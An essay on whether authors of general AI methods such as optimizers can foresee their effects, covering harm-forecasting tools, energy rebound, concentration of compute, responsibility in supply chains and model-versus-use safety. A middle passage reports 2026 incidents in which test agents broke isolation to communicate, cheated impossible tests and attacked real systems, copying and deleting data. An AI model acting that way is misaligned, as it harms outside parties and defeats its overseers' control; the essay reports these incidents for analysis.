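Farsight runs beside the window where the user writes a prompt. It converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to find similar news reports in a database of AI incidents. If the prompt is for a therapy chatbot, for example, Farsight displays a warning symbol that the user can click to see reports of similar products that went wrong. A language model also proposes possible uses, the people each use would affect, and the harms they might suffer. Farsight shows these in a branching diagram,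 where the user can change, delete or add items.

Before building their tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who regularly wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six did. The group rated ideas for the tool out of five, giving 4.1 to having AI suggest uses and 2.4 to a list of the latest incidents, which suggests that they wanted help with their own product more than general warnings.

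Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight on 42 people. After using it, participants were better at identifying a prompt's possible harms without its help. They found it more useful than existing resources, and reported thinking more about end users and about harms beyond the immediate ones. This is the best evidence here that a tool can help people foresee a wider range of harms. It is consistent with the Stanford review, in which panellists noticed issues that researchers had missed.

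However, the test did not show that naming more harms means predicting better. The applications were only prototypes, so it could not establish which of the harms would happen. Farsight also starts from a prompt, which usually means that somebody has already chosen an application. The inventors of an optimizer could ask a language model to suggest applications, but its suggestions, and any matches with past incidents, would come from what people have already written. Such a tool is more likely to help authors who have overlooked something others know than to help them foresee a use nobody has thought of.

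### A list is not a forecast

Defenders of the argument from application have a good reply. Anyone can list possible harms, and a machine can now write a longer list in seconds, but an author still does not know how likely or how large each harm is. Knowing that fraud is possible does not tell us whether it will make up 1% of uses or 8%, and in the invented example that difference decides whether the method is good or bad. Longer lists may even make matters worse, because a reader who gets 50 warnings has less attention for the three that matter.

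The history of GPT-2 supports those who doubt that likely uses can be foreseen. The fears that led OpenAI to hold back the larger versions in 2019 were reasonable, but they did not come true that year. A prediction can be right and still come years too early to guide a decision. Models can also acquire skills that their developers discover only when someone happens to ask for them, and nobody can estimate the probability of a use that no one has thought of.

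I think this reply succeeds against lists that contain only the word "could". Such a list cannot be wrong, which is why several predictions in the table were impossible to judge. Forecasters can do better by attaching a probability and a date. Brundage and colleagues might have written, "There is a 60% chance that by 2024 criminals will steal at least $1 million by faking a person on a video call." A common way to score such a forecast, the Brier score, is

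(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 60% forecast would have scored 0.16 because the Arup theft took place, and would have scored 0.36 otherwise. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. After a few dozen forecasts, we would know whether AI researchers can beat that, and a conference could collect them cheaply.

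Many decisions also need much less precision than the reply assumes. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 and would prevent a harm of $1 million. It is worth having if the harm is more than 1% likely, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the probability is 5% or 50%. Waiting for a clearer estimate is also risky, since the harm may come first.

The reply is most persuasive for a method like Muon. If its inventors followed both routes and used every tool, they would list nearly everything people do with neural networks, weighted somewhat towards projects that spend heavily on computing. Each use's share of that list would be roughly its share of the whole field. Researchers could estimate these shares, as Kalluri and colleagues did for one part of the field, but a single good survey would do this better than a thousand authors guessing separately.

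## Effects that do not depend on any one application

The second main objection to the argument from application is that some effects come from the research itself or from the sum of all uses, so an author can discuss them without naming a use. Muon's inventors, for example, could discuss such effects even though they would learn little from listing the method's likely uses, which would cover nearly the whole field.

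The middle claim relies on our not knowing the mix of good and bad uses, but some effects hardly depend on that mix. Electricity use, for example, depends on how much people generate and in what form, since a video takes far more electricity than a sentence, but a fraudulent video takes no more than an honest one.

### Energy and the rebound problem

If a new method halves the energy each training run takes, total energy use falls only if developers carry out fewer than twice as many runs. In a hypothetical case, developers carry out 100 runs a year at 10 gigawatt-hours each, for a total of 1,000 gigawatt-hours, and a new optimizer then cuts each run to 5. The yearly total falls to 750 gigawatt-hours if they now carry out 150 runs, but rises to 1,250 if they carry out 250.

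The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call *elasticity*. If the price of a run halves and the elasticity is ε, the number of runs is multiplied by 2^ε and total energy by 2^(ε−1).

| Elasticity (ε) | Change in runs | Change in total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

A *rebound effect* is extra use that cancels part of a saving. When the extra use exceeds the saving, people often call it Jevons' paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased coal consumption. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand for computing must be elastic.

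The table is based on the assumption that halving the computation halves the price of the whole project, which is rarely true. In the invented budgets given earlier, computing made up 80% of a language-model company's costs and 2% of a hospital's, so halving it would cut total costs by 40% for the company and 1% for the hospital. Each would have to double its training to use as much energy as before, and a 1% saving gives the hospital almost no reason to do so. A large rebound is therefore most likely among developers for whom computing is already a large share of costs.

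According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet global electricity demand from data centres grew by 17% in 2025, and demand from those focused on AI grew by 50%. The agency expects total data-centre demand to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

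These figures are consistent with a large rebound but do not prove one. The number of people using the major AI services tripled in a year, and some of them would have come anyway. Developers also introduced video generation and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds in a simulation that halving the price of AI more than doubles its use, but this result depends on how the simulation represents demand. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls rebound one of the mechanisms with the most empirical support. It adds that people may spend the time or money they save on something else that uses energy, which would not appear in a data centre's electricity bill.

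*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload rose by 340%, but that better efficiency limited the growth in their energy use to between 20% and 70%. Whether efficiency saved energy depends on how much the workload would have grown without it. If the workload would have doubled anyway, energy use would have doubled too, and efficiency prevented part of that increase. If the workload would have grown by only 10%, energy use would have grown by only 10% as well, so the efficiency gains led to more energy use, not less.

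The IEA expects the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to stay short until at least the end of 2027. A company that cannot buy more chips will probably run the ones it has all day. A better optimizer then lets it do more or larger training runs, but barely changes its electricity bill.

Authors can state the break-even point for a rebound before a method leaves the laboratory, even though they can't predict the rebound itself. Without knowing any application, the inventors of Kestrel, the hypothetical optimizer that needs 40% less computation for large models, could write that total energy for this kind of training will fall unless the amount of training grows by more than two thirds. The 2023 NeurIPS guidelines list severe environmental damage among the possible harms of methods as well as applications, but their example covers only what "the application" would encourage.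 An optimizer's inventors could easily conclude that this item doesn't apply to them.

### Who can use the gain

A method that saves computing is worth most to those who do a lot of it. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five companies now spend more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Not all of this money goes into AI, but few universities or small firms could pay for even one of the resulting data centres.

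A method can widen this gap if it works better in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives made-up numbers for mixture of experts, an architecture that activates only part of a network for each token. The architecture might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Suppose a university can afford the smaller run and a company the larger. The company starts with 100,000 times as much computing as the university. After both adopt the method, the company's advantage is equivalent to having about 364,000 times as much, even though the method is free and also helps the university.

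Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that much research on models has been of this kind. They think it mainly made larger amounts of computing usable at all, because very large training runs tend to become unstable or very slow, or run out of memory. A developer who cannot afford such a run gains little from a technique that keeps it stable.

On the other hand, cheaper training lets more people build models that only a few companies could build before. Muon helped both DeepSeek and the much smaller Portuguese project. A method can therefore spread older abilities more widely while concentrating the newest ones, so it may be fair to say both that it "democratises AI" and that it "concentrates power".

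People also disagree about whether concentration is bad. A government can supervise five companies more easily than 5,000, but the owners of those five have more power over everyone else. An author can report how the saving changes with the size of the run without settling that dispute. If an optimizer saves 5% in the smallest test and 30% in the largest, readers can tell that the companies with the largest runs will benefit most. The main obstacle is that most authors cannot afford runs as large as those of the leading companies, so they may not know whether the trend continues at that scale.

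### How small gains become fast progress

Small efficiency gains multiply, as in the earlier example of a hundred papers that each cut the cost of training by 1%. Sixty-six independent methods that each make training 2% more efficient would together make it about 3.7 times as efficient.

Patel and Han found the same figure, 3.7, by experiment. They studied pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for a model, covering its architecture, optimizer and settings. They then trained small models on different combinations of older and newer recipes and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better recipes had made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data had made it 12 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent,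 so together they imply that training became roughly 44 times as efficient.

Optimizers account for only part of the 3.7, and data mattered more in these tests. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ calculations, far too few to show what a method contributes by making a huge run possible.

The best public evidence for the largest models is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record gives loss as log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in text it had not seen. A lower figure means better prediction.

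Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has since grown at a rate of about 17% a year.

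The figures combine the effects of better methods, better data and more computing, so nobody can tell from them how much optimizers contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that the sudden change came when OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once with more computing power. If gw is right, the change is a less alarming sign of what is to come, but it shows how small improvements can accumulate unnoticed.

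Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI made great progress through later stages of training in the nearly three years between them. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of test data was small.

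The companies' plans for the figures matter more here than the exact slope. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, but shares the aim of avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* consider a limit on perplexity useful but easy to game, and prefer other ways of slowing down. All of them treat the speed of general progress as a safety issue, and they can do so without saying what anyone will use the models for.

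This exposes a weakness in the direct path test, which covers only harmful applications. The test exempts generic optimizers, apparently because their link to any particular harm is remote. It therefore omits their direct and intended effect, which is faster training.

If the exemption were abolished, many papers would probably just add the same sentence, "This work may accelerate AI progress". It would be better to keep the exemption on the condition that authors report how much computing their method saves, at which sizes of run, and whether the saving remains when the method is combined with other recent improvements. Many optimizer papers already report the first figure. If they also reported the other two, someone could add up the savings from a whole year of papers.

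### Harm before anyone has a product

A model can also harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI had not realised that some of the tests were impossible to pass as intended, and agents facing them began looking for ways to cheat.

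In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. A third stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

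Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they did. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other incident as serious, so such events seem to be rare. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. However, isolation does not address cases in which testers give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one such case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model took unauthorised actions.

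These incidents challenge the premise that a method affects people only through its uses. The premise survives if a test counts as a use, but then it is no longer true that the researchers do not know the uses, because a developer chooses its own tests. The developer may also have removed protections that customers' versions have. Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, so waiting for a product before considering harm would have meant ignoring the models when they were least restricted.

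The lesson applies mainly to people who train and test powerful models, and to authors whose experiments give an agent access to real computers. It applies less to the inventors of an optimizer, who don't run these tests and whose method contributes to an incident only by helping somebody train a more capable model.

### One paper's share

Defenders of the argument from application can accept all four effects and still say that no single paper is responsible for a noticeable part of them. They can add that the parts are hard to separate. Suppose a training run costs $100 and two methods each halve its cost. Whichever one developers adopt first saves $50 and the other saves $25, even though the methods are equally good.

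Logarithms remove this particular difficulty if the gains multiply. When the whole field improves by a factor G and one method contributes a factor g, the method's share is

log g / log G

In the example, G is 4 and each g is 2, so each method gets half the credit in either order. If G is instead Patel and Han's factor of 3.7, a method that makes training 2% more efficient accounts for about 1.5% of six years of improvement in published recipes, and one that cuts computation by 40% would account for about 39%. Whether one paper's share is tiny therefore has to be checked for each paper.

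The formula does not cover methods that work only in combination, or methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. It also does not account for the possibility that other researchers would have published the same method a few months later, in which case even an excellent paper only made it available that much sooner.

A small percentage change in a very large total can be worth reporting. A method that cut data centres' electricity use by 1% would save nearly 5 terawatt-hours a year. By the IEA's estimate, that is more electricity than simple AI text queries would use if they replaced all the world's conventional internet searches.

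The reply about attribution is therefore a good reason not to ask every author to discuss the climate or the future of AI, since forecasting the total in each of a thousand papers would waste a great deal of time. It does not justify leaving out the measurements, because nobody can calculate the total unless authors report the parts. Nor does it apply to the test incidents, where investigators know which company ran which test and when.

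### Faster progress towards what?

The other reply is that faster progress is good or bad only because of what people do with it. Better models may lead sooner to both a cancer drug and more fraud, and an author who cannot weigh these uses cannot say whether faster progress is good. On this view, the objection only moves the original problem from one method to the whole field.

Much of this is right, since even the value of the electricity depends on what it achieves. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035 if people overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electrical energy it expects data centres to consume in 2030. Whether the saving happens will depend on how people use AI in factories and power grids.

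But the effect of speed can also depend on how quickly other work, such as building safeguards, progresses. Suppose a dangerous ability arrives in 2030 and a reliable safeguard in 2032, leaving people exposed for two years. If better training methods bring the ability forward to 2029 but don't speed up the safeguard, people are exposed for three years. If better models also help researchers finish the safeguard a year sooner, the exposure is still two years, and everyone gets the benefits earlier. The result depends on which kind of work the methods speed up more, and researchers can study that without a list of applications.

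Larsen and colleagues think slowing down AI is urgent, but someone who expects safeguards to be easy, or who gives more weight to patients waiting for treatments, could reasonably want to go faster. The reply works against an author who declares an optimizer harmful because it speeds up AI, and to that extent the middle claim holds. The reply does not support the strong claim, because all of these people could use a figure for how much faster training has become.

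The reply is weakest when the damage happens before the models are put to use. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion in July 2026, regardless of what people later do with the models that OpenAI was testing.

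## Who should assess consequences, and when

People who argue that a method's impact depends on its application often conclude that whoever builds and deploys the application should assess that impact. This conclusion could hold even if authors can say something useful about a method's effects before its use is known, but only if deployers would assess those effects better than authors and would have the information and power to do so.

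### The case for leaving it to deployers

A hospital that buys a program for sorting X-rays knows how ill its patients are, how long they wait, which laws it must obey and who handles complaints. The inventors of the optimizer used to train the program know none of this, and they would have to forecast the mistakes that the hospital can count.

Early assessment also takes time. If a thousand authors each spend two hours on an impact statement, they spend 2,000 hours in total, about a year of one person's work. An expert who spent that year watching X-ray programs in hospitals would probably learn more about them than the thousand authors could.

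Requiring every researcher to assess consequences also tends to produce boilerplate, such as ICML's stock statement. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that teams commonly gave ethics paperwork to contractors because it could take a surprising amount of time. A contractor who does the paperwork for another team's model is unlikely to change how that team builds it.

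Many researchers would probably welcome waiting until a method's use is known. A survey of AI researchers by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that they want the public involved in later stages rather than early ones. It also found that researchers and the public differ on who is responsible for keeping AI safe in use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The main objection to waiting is that deployers learn about the effects when it is harder to address them. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

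Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them as well, a problem Collingridge called *entrenchment*.

An optimizer can become entrenched in a similar way, even though a developer can switch to another one for the next training run by changing a few lines of code. It is much harder to replace the models already trained with it, the products that rely on those models, and the working habits of a hospital that has used one of those products for two years.

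Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the dilemma, and proposed making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Collingridge also advised keeping several technical options available, and was wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage closely with the rest of his argument.

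This advice is useful to people upstream because they can follow some of it without knowing the application. A company can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot get back weights that it has published. Publishing a method is just as hard to reverse, but its inventors can still make mistakes easier to discover, for instance by releasing their tests so that others can repeat them on new data.

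Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, raises a strong objection to Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because people had neither the foresight nor the means to monitor it. Croy argues that if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge says, there is no reason to prefer the easily corrected option.

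Croy answers that most technologies fall between the extremes of complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908, because they had decades of experience with cars. A new optimizer is more like the electric car, since people have been training neural networks for many years.

A rough forecast is often enough. Suppose a firm can build its X-ray program so that it is easy to swap models. In this invented example, the flexible design adds $20,000 to the cost of the program but cuts the cost of replacing a bad model from $500,000 to $50,000. The design is worth having if the chance of a replacement is greater than 20,000/450,000, or about 4.4%. Croy is right that the firm must predict something, but it only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 4.4%.

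### Reckless or negligent

Collingridge's remedy concerns which decisions are wise, while the philosopher Heather Douglas asks when a researcher is to blame for an unintended effect. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003) uses a distinction that is also common in law. A person is *reckless* if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if they create one unknowingly but should have known.

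Suppose you set fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads to a neighbour's land. You were negligent if you never thought about how to control it, and reckless if you knew it might spread and lit it anyway. You are responsible for the damage in both cases. But some risks are reasonable. Douglas gives the example of speeding through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital, rather than for fun.

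Negligence depends on how much foresight we can reasonably expect of someone. The usual test is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to other people, because scientists work in close communities and routinely discuss the implications of their research. We can therefore often find out what a competent colleague would have noticed.

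Kestrel, the hypothetical optimizer with lower accuracy on rare categories, shows how the test could work. If its inventors measured this accuracy gap but left it out of their paper, knowing that people would use Kestrel to train medical classifiers, they were arguably reckless. If they never looked for a gap, although researchers in their field commonly do, they were negligent. But if a council's clerks stop opening letters because a program trained with Kestrel summarises them, the inventors were neither reckless nor negligent, since no competent colleague would have predicted it.

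This standard could be too lenient if a whole field has bad habits. Almost none of the influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied mentioned possible harm, so ignoring it was normal. But a reasonable person may have to be more careful than most people are, as a driver must be where everybody speeds. Douglas accepts that scientists may have to think more deeply about the implications of their work than they are used to doing.

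Part of Douglas's standard is too demanding for a general method. Douglas wants scientists whose knowledge could do both good and harm to ensure that the good outweighs the harm. If the middle claim is true, the inventors of an optimizer cannot know whether they have done this. They can still avoid hiding a risk they have found or neglecting one they could easily have looked for.

### Can a researcher hand the duty on?

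Some jobs relieve people of ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes. Douglas argues that this is acceptable only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. An author who leaves deployers to assess a method's consequences relies on a similar arrangement, so it matters whether anyone downstream can do so.

Douglas doubts that outsiders could take over the whole duty of assessing consequences. Researchers make many choices deep inside a project, such as how to classify doubtful data, and these may not be visible in the published paper. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, scientists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe investigated and found that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. To take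 over such work, overseers would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, so scientists would lose most of their independence.

Deployers cannot make the inventors' choices for them. By the time a hospital assesses its X-ray program, the inventors of the optimizer used to train it have long since decided what to test, and the hospital may not even know which optimizer the developers used. The hospital can take over assessing only its own patients' care.

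Nuclear weapons are an extreme comparison for an optimizer, so the duty to be careful is lighter. Avoiding negligence might mean a few more days of testing and a paragraph about the results. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* limits responsibility for unintended uses to those that are "readily foreseeable". It also says people can share blame. If somebody deliberately released a virus that researchers had made more dangerous, that person would be most to blame, but the researchers might be to blame too.

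### Always somebody else's job

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 engineers who worked at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. They lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one were men. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought someone else in the AI supply chain should deal with it.

One academic, who had developed a general procedure for optimizing models (a case very close to Muon), described the possible applications as "potentially endless" and saw no cause for concern beyond the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Another comparison from this end of the chain was with a machine for making pipes, which a customer might use to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

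An engineer in the middle of the chain had combined existing components into a machine-translation demonstration. The engineer did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had built, and thought that "final responsibility" for the output lay with the client who deployed it. Closer to the users, the technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality products for defence companies was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, which let the lead "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

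In these interviews, even people close to the users found a reason to pass responsibility on, which undermines the idea that it moves downstream until someone accepts it. People nearer to the application did not always have the right knowledge either. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like or how its light affected the images.

Some engineers acted when they saw how people would use their work. A client asked one team for "object tracking", but the videos showed garment workers on shifts from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. The engineer who watched the videos realised the system would record resting workers as doing nothing. The team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection program into one that identifies people. Anyone determined could still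 have trained such a program, but it would have taken more work.

Widder and Nafus blame much of the problem on *modularity*, the practice of building software from separate parts so that each developer can ignore the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages developers to treat the effects of the whole system as outside their responsibility. They conclude that ethics checklists often fail because following them would require developers to see and control much more of the system than they can.

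They describe three alternatives. Developers could keep the division of labour and each add what they know to a document that accompanies the model. They could strengthen the links between organisations, with customers asking harder questions and contracts requiring suppliers to answer. Or they could give up on general-purpose parts and build each system with the people it will affect. In one such project, a team met with community health workers weekly for 19 months to design a form for new patients. The last approach hardly suits an optimizer, which has no particular community of users, but the other two could work for it.

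Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and Widder and Nafus found some participants through existing contacts. But the study shows that responsible people at every stage can sincerely believe that assessing consequences is someone else's job.

### When developers know the harmful use

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) tests whether these attitudes come from not knowing the application. It draws on interviews with 11 men involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes. They all knew that the main danger was pornography made without the subject's consent. Research from 2019 had found that such pornography made up 96% of deepfakes online, and the project's leaders publicly opposed this use.

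Several participants nevertheless thought only the user was to blame. One said blaming anyone else would be like blaming "the people that make the paint and the canvas" for an offensive picture, an argument close to the neutrality thesis. Others compared the software to Photoshop. Many also thought stopping would achieve nothing because the technology was already widely available.

The leaders also argued that they had no control, because their licence allowed anyone to use the code for any purpose, a principle known in the free software movement as Freedom 0. However, one of the leaders who complained about this had helped choose the licence. A different licence would have been easy to choose at first. By the time of the interviews, changing the licence had become very hard, much as Collingridge would have predicted, because it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

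The leaders could still discourage misuse. They banned people who asked for help with pornography, and one participant thought that built-in restrictions "would stop a lot of people" who lacked the skill to remove them. Others called such restrictions pointless because a good programmer could remove them, and feared that users would move to a copy of the software run by people with no rules. One leader sometimes saw evidence of pornographic use in crash reports but ignored it and used the reports to improve the software. In Douglas's terms, the charge against this leader would be recklessness rather than negligence, because the leader knew about the misuse.

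Widder and colleagues conclude that we should distinguish harm caused by how people build software from harm caused by how they use it. Programmers can correct a bug or a biased dataset, and open code helps them find these flaws. But corrections don't help when the software works as intended and people use it for a harmful purpose, and open code makes that harm easier to spread.

The project was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so others may do less. Knowing the application did not settle who was responsible, which is important for the argument that impact depends on the application. Participants who could not claim ignorance said instead that they lacked control.

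### From an optimizer to a hospital

Another invented example shows what each participant in a supply chain could contribute. A company uses Kestrel to train a model that classifies images. A product firm adapts the model to mark urgent X-rays, and a hospital uses the product to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first.

Each year the hospital takes 1,000 urgent X-rays, of which 100 show rare conditions. The table compares the program with an otherwise identical one trained with AdamW.

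| X-rays marked as urgent | Trained with Kestrel | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Common conditions (900) | 846 | 839 |
| Rare conditions (100) | 64 | 71 |
| All urgent X-rays (1,000) | 910 | 910 |

Both programs find 91% of urgent cases, so a firm that checks only the total will see no difference. But Kestrel leaves seven more patients with rare conditions in the ordinary queue, and seven fewer with common ones. Whether this is worse for patients depends on how quickly each condition progresses and how long the queue is. The hospital knows both, but it has no reason to consider the question unless someone tells it that the programs miss different kinds of cases. Kestrel's inventors know this, but they don't know how long the hospital's queue is.

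| | What they know | What they can change | What they should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's inventors | How Kestrel performed in their tests, including on rare categories | The optimizer and the tests, before publication | The gap, how they measured it and what they did not test |
| Model trainer | The training data and the choice of optimizer | Both of these, and whether to release the weights | Which optimizer they used, what the data lack and when the model changes |
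| Product firm | The task, and how the program performs on sample X-rays | The cut-off for "urgent", and the choice of model | Results for each type of condition, and which X-ray machines they tested |
| Hospital | Its patients, machines, waiting times and missed cases | The order of reading, extra checks and whether to use the program | Missed cases and unexpected uses, back to the firm |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the last organisation in such a chain may not know about a risk. Suppliers may withhold information, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when several parts work together, as it does here if the queue is long. The paper proposes keeping the user mainly responsible but giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent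 harm. This principle fits the table well, because it doesn't require the inventors to know about hospital queues or the hospital to understand optimizers.

Warnings can also get lost. If each of the three handovers from the inventors to the hospital has a 70% chance of passing on the warning, independently of the others, it arrives only about 34% of the time. The hospital can improve those odds by asking the firm directly for results on rare conditions. A warning can go out of date after it arrives. According to research discussed by the law review site Jotwell, constant change in suppliers and data is one of the features that make accountability difficult. If the trainer switches optimizers, the hospital may be relying on results for an earlier model.

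Without records of who knew and did what, each organisation can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. In this chain, a written record would also help a doctor who notices that the program keeps missing one rare condition and needs to know whom to tell.

### Duties that survive ignorance

Authors have fewer duties when they don't know how their method will be used. Kestrel's inventors have no duty to estimate how many patients will wait too long, or to judge whether Kestrel will do more good than harm. They cannot monitor hospitals they don't know about, and it would be unfair to blame them for a use that no competent colleague would have foreseen.

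Other duties depend only on what the inventors know about their own work or could easily find out. They should report weaknesses they have found, run the inexpensive tests that a careful colleague would expect, and say what they did not test. They should also think harder before taking a step they cannot reverse, especially releasing trained weights or granting a licence that permits every use. This extra thought matters less when they publish an ordinary optimizer, which researchers have good reasons to do.

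Inventors may also learn of a use after publication, as Redmon did when the military took an interest in his vision algorithm. If a hospital's missed cases are traced to Kestrel two years after publication, its inventors can no longer say they know of no application. They cannot withdraw the method, but they can add a warning to the code, alert the developers they know to be using it, and try to fix the fault.

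## General-purpose models: assessing the model or assessing the use

The developers of a large language model, like the inventors of an optimizer, don't know most of the future uses of their work. But they can give the model tasks and watch what it does, whereas an optimizer does nothing until somebody trains a model with it. The newer form of the dispute is about how much testing a model reveals, and whether safety work should concentrate on the model or on its uses.

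### A phishing email is an email

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for assessing uses. They argue that, with a few exceptions, we can't answer questions about AI safety by examining a model alone. Safety depends largely on where and how people deploy the model, so we have to "specify a particular context" before the question makes sense.

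Their main example is phishing. A fraudster's email might remind an employee of a deadline and ask the employee to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the fraudster does not need to show it to the model. An honest manager might ask for nearly the same email. If the requests look identical, a model that refuses 90% of the fraudsters will also refuse 90% of the managers. Its developers can change the percentage, but they cannot train the model to use information it never receives.

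Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

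They conclude that most defences against misuse belong downstream, where attackers use what a model produces. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies that run models can also look for misuse after it happens. An analyst who reads hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model that must judge a single request.

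Narayanan and Kapoor's position is closer to the middle claim, combined with a view about where defences work best. Their claim that safety questions need a context sounds, on its own, like the strong claim applied to models, but they also want outside experts to do more *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harm. They would use it to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. Testers can learn this about a model before anyone knows who the attackers will be.

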